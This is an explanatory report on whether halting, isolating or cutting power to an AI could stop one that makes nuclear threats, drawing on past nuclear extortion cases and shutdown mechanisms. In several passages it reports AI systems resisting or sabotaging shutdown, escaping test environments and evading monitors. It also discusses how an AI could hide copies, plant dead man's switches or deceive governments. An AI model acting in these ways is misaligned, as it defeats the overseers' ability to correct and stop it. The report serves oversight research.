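# Could Shutting Down Computers and Networks Stop an AI That Makes Nuclear Threats?

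## What arrest does to a nuclear extortionist, and the argument for doing the same to an AI

Nuclear extortion means using a nuclear threat to obtain money or some other concession. American authorities have received more than a hundred such threats since 1970, nearly all of them bluffs. They respond much as they do to other extortion. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) tries to find and arrest whoever made the threat, while government scientists work out whether a bomb might exist and, if so, search for it.

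An AI system could in principle make the same kind of threat. Police could not physically detain it, but it would run on computers with owners, power supplies and network connections. Isolating a data centre, revoking access to rented machines or cutting internet links might therefore serve the same purpose as an arrest. No AI has demanded concessions under a nuclear threat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that many scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and that evidence for one step of a scenario does not automatically support the rest. The second point matters here because the idea of "arresting" an AI combines several separate claims.

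The AI would need nuclear leverage, meaning a believable ability to cause, or help cause, a nuclear detonation or nuclear war, used to obtain concessions. Very few human extortionists have come close to having it.

### The FBI and the Nuclear Emergency Search Team

In 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note typed in red on his windshield. The writer claimed that a uranium bomb was hidden in the city and demanded money and safe passage out of the country. As Cameron Reed recounts in an American Physical Society newsletter, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the country's nuclear programme, had no procedure for such a threat. A second, handwritten note included a drawing of the device that an expert judged roughly accurate. Its return address was an abandoned house, but neighbours told officers about a boy, aged 14, who mowed the lawn there. His handwriting matched the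 note, and there turned out to be no bomb.

In May 1974, the FBI received a threat that changed government practice. A letter demanded $200,000 and warned that a nuclear bomb would go off somewhere in Boston if nobody left the money at a particular location. William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had to assemble a search team quickly. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two US nuclear security officials, call the result a debacle in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). Scientists and equipment landed at different airports, and the team lacked even the power drills it needed to fit radiation detectors into rented vans. The letter was a hoax.

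President Gerald Ford did not want this to happen again, and on 18 November 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission issued a memorandum giving its Nevada office responsibility for finding lost or stolen nuclear weapons and material and for responding to nuclear bomb threats. The memorandum became the basis for the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), according to *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009). Team members kept their ordinary jobs at the weapons laboratories and agreed to deploy in a crisis. The government did not acknowledge the team's existence until 1977, when officials concluded that it would have to work with local police.

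Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the FBI leads the response to any nuclear threat inside the United States, so its agents run the investigation and make the arrest. NEST provides scientific advice on whether the threat is plausible, where a device might be and how to make it safe. Most of its work ends in a decision not to deploy. Reed explains that since 1978 a programme coordinated from the Livermore weapons laboratory has judged each threat on the resolve of whoever made it, its technical feasibility and its operational practicality, with two teams cross-checking each other. By 1996 NEST could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment to a site, but Richelson reports that no deployment until then had involved more than 45 people.

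Counts of the threats vary with what they include, but in every count almost all were hoaxes. Richelson's book on NEST lists 103 nuclear extortion events between 1970 and 1993, according to a Federation of American Scientists review. His summary for the National Security Archive counts more than 100 threats and incidents from 1974 to 1996, and a dozen deployments. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reported in 1986 that the FBI had investigated more than 70 threats and NEST had responded to 20 of them, all but one a hoax. Reed counts about 350 since 1970, but includes threats to attack reactors and to scatter radioactive material.

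Two nuclear threats from 1975 ended differently. Someone signing as "Fision" wrote to the Union Oil Company of California claiming to have hidden a 20-kiloton device on its property in the Los Angeles area. Forty NEST members searched for three days and found nothing, and the FBI caught the author, who went to prison. The other letter demanded $30 million for not detonating a bomb in New York City and included a drawing by someone who clearly knew some nuclear physics. FBI agents left a dummy ransom at the drop site, but nobody collected it and the writer never made contact again. The threat lapsed without an arrest, presumably because there was no bomb.

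No extortionist on record had a working nuclear weapon, so the evidence about arrest comes from bluffers and from one man who had two cans of powder.

### Wilmington, 1979

On 26 January 1979, a temporary worker at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, finished his day shift, then drove back at 10:50 that night and went in with the night shift. He got past the entrance with a Florida driver's licence, which had the same blue background as the badge he thought he needed. Builders had removed one gate, and a door that was normally locked stood slightly open. He took two five-gallon cans of uranium dioxide powder, loaded them into his car and left just before midnight. The fullest account is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979).

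The plant's general manager found a letter and a sample of the powder at his office door at about eight on Monday morning. The writer identified the two cans by serial number and weight, about 145 pounds (66 kg) together. He demanded $100,000 in cash by Thursday 1 February. Otherwise, he said, he would send samples to newspaper editors, senators, anti-nuclear leaders and others. If the money still did not come, he would scatter the powder from one can through a large American city, and then the powder from the other through a second city unless he received a further $100,000.

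Two cans were indeed missing. Hendry (1980), writing for General Electric in *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident*, maintains that the company's accounting system had caught the loss before management received the note. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safeguards Summary Event List* (1980) reports that the two discoveries happened at the same time. The FBI had confirmation within hours that this was not an ordinary hoax, and it took over the investigation the same day.

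Scientists at Los Alamos quickly assessed the threat for FBI headquarters and thought it was real (LASL, *One Hour Technical and Operational Assessment*, 1979). The sum demanded was low, particularly if several people had to share it, so they inferred that a plant employee was acting alone for money, despite some indications of helpers. Murray Miron, a psycholinguist at Syracuse University, also studied the letter. *Threat Analysis* (Miron and Douglas, 1979), written for police later that year, describes his method of searching a threat's wording for clues to its author's origins, background and psychology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the combined analyses correctly described someone without technical training who probably worked at the plant, and investigators narrowed their list of suspects. It is less clear how agents then identified one man. Livermore's report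 on Miron's preliminary findings is dated 1 February, the day of the arrest, so the linguistic work may have done more to confirm a suspicion than to produce one.

Before his own deadline, the thief sent a second vial to the Wilmington newspaper with a note dated 30 January. The note said of the contents, in part, "It is radioactive. It is death." The editor gave both to the FBI, and agents arrested a man on 1 February. *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot* (1979), a Reuters story in a New Zealand newspaper, the Press, named him as David Dale, aged 39. Dale told the agents where the cans were, and they recovered the powder that day from a field about 8 km from the plant. General Electric got all of it back. NEST had not yet found the cans, but its scientists told the Los Angeles Times that they would have found them within 48 hours.

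Dale received a fifteen-year sentence. Prosecutors charged him with extortion because the Atomic Energy Act allowed life imprisonment only if they could prove intent to injure the United States or help a foreign power (Wolf, 1981, *Cornerback Security*). Without that proof, the maximum sentence for stealing nuclear material was ten years.

Four weeks after the arrest, the Deputy Attorney General wrote to President Carter that the "successful and timely results" at Wilmington indicated that existing procedures for domestic threats were adequate (Department of Justice, 1979). That conclusion rested heavily on an easy case. Dale's powder was low-enriched, meaning it held too little of the fissile isotope uranium-235 to make a bomb. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission spokesman said at the time that a person would have to stand in a visible cloud of it for about ten minutes to be injured. Dale could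 have frightened a city and embarrassed his employer, but he had no nuclear leverage in the sense used here. He was also an amateur, and his employer could detect the theft by counting its cans.

### What an AI runs on

A person is in one place. An AI may not be, and the difference comes from how people store and run these systems.

When a company trains an AI model, it adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are saved as a file, which does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and gives it an input. Each running session is called an instance. Thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights, each on a different task, and stopping one doesn't stop the others.

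Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In this report, a copy means weights stored or running somewhere else, with or without the original's memory and credentials. Memory means saved notes and records of earlier work, and credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let software into other systems. A copy without memory or credentials would have the original's general abilities but no information about a particular plot.

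The most capable models need many specialised chips working together, usually in data centres, which are large buildings with their own power connections, cooling and network lines. Most organisations that use AI do not own a data centre but rent computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, through an account that the provider can suspend. An AI with access to such an account can start programs on the rented computers while running on different computers itself. Suspending the account may therefore deprive the AI of a tool but leave it running elsewhere.

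Shutdown means stopping an AI from running by a software command, by taking away its computers or by cutting their power. Isolation means disconnecting a computer or a whole site from outside networks, though whatever is inside may keep running.

### Which parts of an arrest a shutdown could reproduce

Dale's arrest had several effects, not all of which came from physically restraining him. Most obviously, it stopped him from acting. He could no longer mail vials or drive to a city with a can of powder. A shutdown would stop an AI more completely, since a prisoner can still talk and plan but software that is not running cannot. But the FBI had to find only one person, while a shutdown has to reach every instance taking part in the threat and any copy able to take over.

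Custody also separates a suspect from accomplices, though Dale seems to have had none. Shutting down or isolating an AI would likewise stop it from giving new orders or receiving news. Human helpers who already had their instructions would remain free, as the rest of a gang does when police arrest one member, but police could arrest them too. A second AI system would have to be shut down separately.

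Shutdown compares less favorably with arrest when investigators need to find stolen material. Arrest stopped Dale and let FBI agents question him, and they recovered the uranium within hours because he told them where to look. An AI has to be running to answer questions, so investigators couldn't question it after a shutdown. They could start a fresh instance from the same weights, but without the original's memory it wouldn't know where anything was. The machines themselves might be more useful, since they can hold logs of what the AI did and messages it sent, provided that nobody destroys those records in the rush to cut the power. Isolation is closer to custody because the AI keeps running, cut off from the outside, and people on site can question it. It might not answer truthfully, though, because it may have none of the reasons to cooperate that a suspect facing fifteen years in prison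 has.

Arrest is also supposed to deter others, but the evidence that it does is thin even for humans. On the day after Dale's arrest, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-02, Attempted Extortion* (1979) warned fuel plants that the case might provoke imitators. L.D.Y. Ong, a policy analyst at the commission, argued for stiffer penalties, but Wolf found that guards at the weapons plants put far more faith in their permission to shoot. Ong himself suspected that the plants' perfect record was partly due to a lack of serious attempts. To expect deterrence to work on AI, we must also assume that other systems would learn of the shutdown, that being stopped would count as a loss to them, and that they would change their conduct as a result. A successful shutdown might do more to deter people who were considering using an AI for extortion.

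Shutdown could therefore serve the first function of arrest very well and the second in part. It is a poor substitute for arrest where the weapon and the information are concerned, and the FBI would need those most if stopping the extortionist did not also stop the bomb.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating shutdown as an arrest can be put as follows.

1. The threat depends on the AI: if the AI is not running, nothing carries the threat out.
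2. The authorities can find the AI's computers and cut them off.
3. They can finish doing so before the AI acts.
4. The attempt neither triggers the act nor provokes the AI into it.
5. No copy remains that can carry out the threat or renew it.

If all five hold, shutdown ends the threat. Each has a counterpart at Wilmington, where events were kind to the FBI.

Dale's cans would have lain harmlessly in a field until someone opened them, so arresting him ended the threat. But an arrest would not have ended a threat made in August 1980, when a man who said he had lost $750,000 at Harvey's casino near Lake Tahoe had a box containing about half a ton of dynamite delivered there, with a demand for $3 million. The box had several independent triggers to prevent anyone from defusing it, and he wrote in his letter that even its creator could not dismantle it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic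 Scientists, technicians studied it for more than 30 hours and then tried to cut the detonators off from the explosive with a shaped charge. The dynamite went off and wrecked much of the evacuated building. Shutting down an AI could likewise leave its threat in place, for instance if it used a dead man's switch, which goes off when an expected signal stops arriving.

Finding Dale took three days, and the theft itself narrowed the search because few people could have walked out with those particular cans. An AI's message might offer fewer clues for attribution, which means establishing which AI system is acting and on whose computers. Analysis like Miron's might suggest which model wrote the message, but a popular model has many users, and every instance of it writes in much the same way. A threat can look technically serious and never be traced to anyone, as happened with the New York letter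 of 1975.

The FBI arrested Dale on the day of the deadline, after he had already delivered one of the samples he was threatening to send. This hardly mattered because the sample was a vial of weakly radioactive powder. With a nuclear weapon, stopping the extortionist after the first delivery would be too late, and software can act faster than a person travelling by car.

Nothing suggests that Dale expected his arrest or had prepared a response to it. An AI that monitored its own computers might notice a shutdown under way, and its response would depend on its aims and on what it had arranged beforehand. No one came forward to continue the plot after Dale's arrest, although Los Alamos had noticed hints that he had helpers. Copies of an AI are a harder problem than accomplices, who may lose heart or confess. A copy with the same memory and credentials could resume the threat exactly where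 the original left off. Sienicki and Sienicki devote a chapter to why a simple "off switch" may not be enough, and its headings include distributed systems and the difficulty of detection.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so moderate confidence in each one justifies little confidence in the argument as a whole. If each premise had a 0.9 probability of being true, independently of the others, the probability that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the premises are not really independent. For example, an undiscovered copy of the AI would make premise 5 false. It would also put premises 3 and 4 in doubt, because it could watch the shutdown and respond while the authorities were still cutting off the original.

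## The kinds of nuclear leverage an AI could hold, and which of them end when it stops running

Premise 1, that nothing carries the threat out if the AI is not running, is true of live threats but not of self-executing ones. A live threat comes to nothing unless the AI, or a copy of it, acts at the time. For example, an AI that threatens to send false attack warnings to two governments on Friday must still be running on Friday to send them. A self-executing threat is one that the AI arranges in advance and that needs no further action from it. If an accomplice has already set a timer on a bomb, the bomb will go off on Friday whatever happens to the AI.

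An AI might get its leverage from human accomplices who hold a device or nuclear material, from influence over a weapon or its command system, from being able to deceive two nuclear states into fighting, or from an arrangement that works without the AI. It might also falsely claim to have one of these.

### Accidents, bluffs and governments' own threats

Leverage involves a demand, but much of the specialist writing on AI and nuclear weapons is about accidents, in which nobody demands anything. For example, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could start a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information.

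Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had entered details of the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified it, and then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found the mistake, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The error could have started a war between two nuclear powers, but nobody was using it for extortion, and no concession would have prevented it.

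Leverage also requires a real ability to carry out the threat. An AI without that ability is bluffing, and it can still win concessions for as long as people believe it, but a shutdown would have no weapon to neutralise.

Governments make nuclear threats too, and some may consult an AI about them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. If a real government followed such advice, the government would hold the leverage, and it would still have its missiles and commanders after the AI was shut down. An AI adviser would have leverage of its own only if it could use its position to extract something, for example by threatening to slant what it told the leadership.

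### Accomplices who hold a device or material

To threaten a city through accomplices, an AI would have to recruit people, keep them quiet and get them a working weapon or the material for one. The nearest analysis is a RAND Corporation study of a more extreme question, whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team concluded an AI would need four things: extinction as an objective, control over key physical systems such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without humans. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

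An AI that wants concessions doesn't need to destroy humanity or outlive it, so one weapon would be enough. It would still need persuasion and physical access, and physical access looks much harder, given that no known extortionist has had a working weapon. An AI could plan more carefully than David Dale did at Wilmington, but somebody would still have to get past the guards and leave with material more dangerous than the powder Dale stole.

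When the AI stops, its accomplices still have the device. Any order they were waiting for will not arrive, and they have lost their planner and perhaps their source of money, which may be enough to end the plot. But they could also decide to sell the device, abandon it or make demands of their own.

### Influence over a weapon or its command system

A government could give an AI influence over nuclear weapons, or the AI could acquire it without permission. Official policy is against the first, at least for the decision to launch. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a "human in the loop" at every step essential to informing or carrying out the president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later that year.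 In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in a shorter, simpler statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Vaddi would not call it an agreement.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the Biden–Xi consensus as encouraging but nonbinding. According to AI Frontiers, Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. Other countries are less clearly committed. In June 2025, Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* was still proposing that leaders extend the Biden–Xi statement to all nine nuclear-armed states.

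All of this still leaves room for AI in nuclear command. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who suggested an early form of the American pledge, told ChinaTalk that people who think it rules AI out are "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be used throughout the system, particularly in early warning and detection, while only the president decides whether to use the weapons.

How far this has gone by late 2026 is only partly public. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, an interview from mid-2026, Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon has been using AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat". They mention the cybersecurity of nuclear command as one area where work continues. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that in August Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, listed modernising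 nuclear command and integrating AI among the Pentagon's current efforts. These accounts are compatible with a good deal of AI in supporting roles and none in the launch decision.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* presents a more worrying picture. It draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering the systems that predict an enemy launch and those that might prevent one. A promise about who authorises an American launch does little to govern an attack on another country's missiles before they are launched.

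AI Frontiers doubts that any government will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It argues that politicians don't give up their most important decision, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. In China the authority to launch rests with one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive about deliberate delegation but weaker about an AI that gains influence nobody meant to give it, because a leader's unwillingness to give up power does not secure a computer network. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that outsiders could exploit an automated launch system to start a war between their enemies. An intruder has less to exploit when people make the launch decisions.

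If an AI had this kind of influence and had to act at the moment of use, stopping it would end the threat. But anything it had already altered would stay altered until someone found it. Commanders might also have to treat parts of their own system as unreliable for days or weeks, which would be serious during a crisis with another nuclear state.

### Pushing two nuclear states towards war

An AI might not need access to a nuclear weapon. Strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately sets off or worsens a conflict between two nuclear-armed states. In the older literature, the third party was usually a smaller nuclear power or an ally, and some later work considered terrorist groups. The third party acts for its own gain, as when a weak state provokes a crisis to draw a powerful patron into its dispute. Recent studies have considered AI, but mostly as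 a tool used by people.

In September 2026 the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda proposed in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that the third party could be an AI that acts for itself and pays for its own computing. The term "self-sovereign" comes from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which defines such a system as one that can sustain itself without continuing human participation. It has to bring in at least as much money as it spends on running the model, renting computers, using outside tools, paying transaction fees and retrying failed work. Panda points out that an AI like this would be far harder to shut down than one running in a laboratory's known cluster.

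An AI could provoke a nuclear crisis without wanting a nuclear war. Panda imagines two rival nuclear states that are both trying to regulate the computing the AI depends on. A crisis between them might distract them from this. To start one, the AI could hire armed groups to cause violence along a disputed border, or forge messages between the two governments. In a slower version, it poses online as a human analyst of one country's missiles and builds a reputation. Then, during a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that the country has moved its warheads forward. The other country believes the evidence because the source has never been wrong, and raises its alert level.

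None of these plans requires access to a nuclear weapon or its command system, so guarding those more closely would not stop them. Keeping a human in the loop might not help either, because the AI would be deceiving that person.

Some of the conditions already exist. AI Frontiers reports that fabricated images have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It adds that governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, and that hypersonic weapons may cut this to under 10 minutes. The Chinese ship incident shows that a false report in the right format can get aircraft into the air. However, that error came from inside the US military, and an outsider would have had more difficulty getting a document into the same channel.

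Nobody has shown, however, that an AI can reliably earn enough money to keep itself running for long. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of freelance-style projects to an acceptable standard. That figure is dated because agents have improved quickly since, but Qu and colleagues also worry that small errors accumulate over long tasks and that systems can break when they modify themselves. Panda's argument could still hold without this part, because an AI could tell the same lies while somebody else paid for its computing.

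Panda also concedes that a reasonably well-aligned AI should not set out to cause nuclear war, and that the false-analyst scenario assumes the target government is not using comparably capable AI to check the evidence. An AI that wanted to keep running would have little to gain from nuclear war, because it would destroy data centres, power stations and the people who maintain them. It might gain more from a crisis that stopped short of war, but it would have to trust two frightened governments to stop in time.

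An AI would also have to fool people, who have sometimes doubted warnings or chosen not to escalate. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw signs of five incoming American missiles in September 1983 and judged that a real attack would be much larger. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Two months later, the Soviet Union readied real warheads in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised his superiors not to match it. Officials stopped the operation against the Chinese ship by checking the report. This record is encouraging, but close calls include only the cases in which somebody had doubts in time.

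Extortion would be harder for an AI to manage than the sabotage Panda describes, because a saboteur can work in secret but an extortionist has to tell somebody about the threat. If an AI threatened to fake evidence of an attack, its victims would have reason to distrust the next alarming evidence they saw. They could also warn the other government, though it might not believe them. Panda notes that a state under pressure could conclude that its adversary was really controlling the AI. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* finds that military command increasingly depends on commercial networks and cloud services, which makes attribution harder in a crisis. The AI's leverage would therefore be weaker the more regularly the two governments talked to each other.

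Shutdown works well against deception if it comes before the AI sends its false evidence. After the evidence is sent, the deception no longer depends on the AI. People and aircraft kept moving because of the report about the Chinese ship after the chatbot had done its part, and turning the chatbot off would have made no difference. Governments would have to correct the false belief themselves. Shutting down the AI would also take away their chance to make it admit what it had done, though it is hard to say how much anyone would trust its confession.

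### Arrangements that need nothing more from the AI

For a self-executing arrangement, the AI would first need a real nuclear device, or real influence over one. It would also need something to set the device off without further instructions, such as a timer, a standing order to accomplices or a dead man's switch. This makes a self-executing arrangement less likely than the corresponding live threat, which the AI would have to act to carry out, because it requires everything the live threat does and a trigger as well.

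The attraction of an automated threat is credibility, because it removes the chance that an extortionist will back out when the time comes to set off the bomb. The Soviet Perimeter system applied a semi-automatic version of this idea to retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether it works for coercion. They asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that humans would control the launch, and others that an automated system would attack if it detected an intervention. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. Members of parliament were nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

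Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They call the effects meaningful but modest, and many respondents did not change their minds. An AI would probably gain less from automation than Russia did in the survey because, unlike Russia, it would first have to convince people that it had a nuclear weapon.

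A threat that runs by itself also has a drawback for the extortionist, because it can go off by mistake or after the victim has given in. To make concessions worth offering, the AI would need some way to cancel the threat, and shutting the AI down might remove the only party able to do so. The whole threat remains after the AI stops, and if it is a dead man's switch, stopping the AI sets it off.

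### False claims

A false claim needs only a message with enough detail to be worrying. Judging by past human hoaxes, it is also by far the most likely form of nuclear leverage. An AI could write a more convincing letter than most human hoaxers have, and it could claim to have accomplices, access to a command system or a dead man's switch as easily as a bomb.

Claims about automation are especially hard to check. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that a state would be very unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, for fear of revealing a weakness, and that any state that could gain by claiming to have one would be tempted to bluff. They add that a reasonable chance that such a claim is true may be enough to make governments consider backing down. All of this would apply to an AI, except that intelligence agencies would know much less about an anonymous AI's arsenal than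 they know about Russia's.

If the AI is bluffing, no danger remains after a shutdown because the threat was never real, but the authorities might not know that. They would have to search to rule out a real device on a timer, and the AI could no longer make a mistake that gave the bluff away. The shutdown would end the AI's demands, but the search would have to continue.

### Sorting the threats

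The table shows when each form of leverage is active, when it can take effect without further action, and what would remain when the AI stopped.

| Leverage | Live if | Self-executing if | Left when the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplices with a device or material | They are waiting for the AI's order | They have a date or a standing order | The accomplices and the device |
| Influence over a weapon or command system | The AI must act at the moment of use | An earlier change takes effect by itself | Any change that nobody has found |
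| Deception of two nuclear states | The AI has yet to send the false evidence | The evidence is already circulating | False beliefs, raised alerts, any fighting already begun |
| An arrangement made in advance | Never | Always | The whole threat |
| A false claim | Never, whatever it says | Never, whatever it says | Uncertainty until a search is complete |

Threats that rely on accomplices are the hardest to classify. Suppose an AI has found three people with a working nuclear device, paid them in full, and told them to set it off on a certain date unless they hear that the government has given in. The authorities then shut the AI down. The threat is self-executing by definition, because it requires nothing more from the AI, but it isn't automatic, because the three people still have to decide to go through with it.

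Whether these people would carry on after a shutdown depends more on their reasons for taking part than on the AI's instructions. Those who did it for money and had already been paid would gain nothing by carrying out the attack, and they would be hunted for it. They might well walk away, particularly if they learned that their employer no longer existed. People who believed in the cause would have no such reason to stop. An AI that understood this would not pay everything in advance, and a shutdown might not cancel what it still owed. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) discusses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that even their authors cannot recall. Halting one of them, The DAO, in 2016 required a contested change to its entire network. Money promised through a smart contract could stay on offer after the AI had stopped running.

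If the government gave in after the shutdown, the AI could not tell the accomplices, who had been instructed to wait for news, and they might not believe anyone else. A shutdown would be safer once investigators knew who the accomplices were or how to reach them. Police can bargain with people or arrest them, which they cannot do with a timer, but they would have to find all three before the date.

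## Halting the model, revoking cloud access and cutting power to the data centre

Even against a live threat, shutdown works only if premise 2 holds and the authorities can find the AI's computers and cut them off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, examined how American authorities might stop an AI that had escaped its operator's control. It concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the AI's electricity fast enough.

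They set out the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs. Cutting the power comes last because it is the costliest measure and the least precise.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has passwords, keys or accounts that no human knows about |
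| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and owners of shared data centres | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
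| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Several of these measures may fail together. The developer might refuse to act or have lost control of the system. The AI might have tampered with the developer's monitoring, making it unreliable, or the people involved might not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

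A nuclear threat from an AI would remove the need to argue about whether the AI is behaving acceptably, although people may well argue about whether an AI really sent it. Coercion would become a bigger problem, because the same message could warn against any attempt at shutdown.

### Finding the right system

A company's own monitoring might catch an AI before it threatened anybody, but the published results are mixed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring of one of its older models, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

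A written demand would make the search easier by giving investigators a text to look for. Anthropic keeps customer data from a newer model, Claude Fable 5, for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If an AI had composed its demand through that service, staff could probably find the account by searching for the wording. They could then see who was paying for the account and what else it had been used for.

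Nobody would have such records if the AI were running on downloaded weights. The physical search would be hard too. Colgan and colleagues explain that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites where a rogue AI could be running are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites where it could have been trained. Investigators might have to start with an incomplete list of the companies that rent out suitable chips.

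### Halting the model

The best evidence that a company can withdraw a model quickly comes from June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

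The government had used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody and left its other models running. The legal scholar Oren Perez discusses the case at length in *The Law of Stop* (2026), citing an Axios headline that said the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic announced the withdrawal the same day.

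Anthropic complied but argued that the order was a misunderstanding. As far as the company could tell, officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the technique.

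A model available to hundreds of millions of people therefore went out of service within a day, and possibly within 90 minutes, on a government order that its developer thought was wrong. This supports premise 2, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible, because everyone knew which company was responsible for the models, the company obeyed, and Fable did not resist.

The order also covered only access, and Anthropic kept the weights. The withdrawal would have cut off an AI making nuclear threats through a customer's account from its model. But if the AI had been running inside Anthropic on a project staffed entirely by Americans, the order, as the company described it, would not have required anyone to turn it off.

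A developer can also stop a single task without withdrawing a model from every customer. OpenAI began to rebuild its controls after agents it was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it immediately paused its frontier models on research-cluster runs where they could execute code. In November it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

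That system covers jobs under OpenAI's own control, so it would be no help against a model running on somebody else's computers.

The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order. According to Axios, under the arrangement OpenAI described in September, an AI monitor reads other models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they used the full half hour, the decision would take about 50 times as long as the shutdown.

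OpenAI wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases, which would remove most of the delay. But an automatic system would have to distinguish real nuclear threats from those in customers' thrillers, which would be far more common at a company with many millions of users.

### Closing accounts and cancelling credentials

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary computer program that acts on the model's output. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only generates a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the email. The model and the program usually run on different companies' servers.

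This division helps the authorities because conventional measures work on the program. A cloud provider can close the program's account, or another company can cancel the password it uses, and both measures work whether or not the model obeys instructions. Instructions alone are unreliable. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. The researchers had contrived those situations, and resistance was much rarer in more realistic tests.

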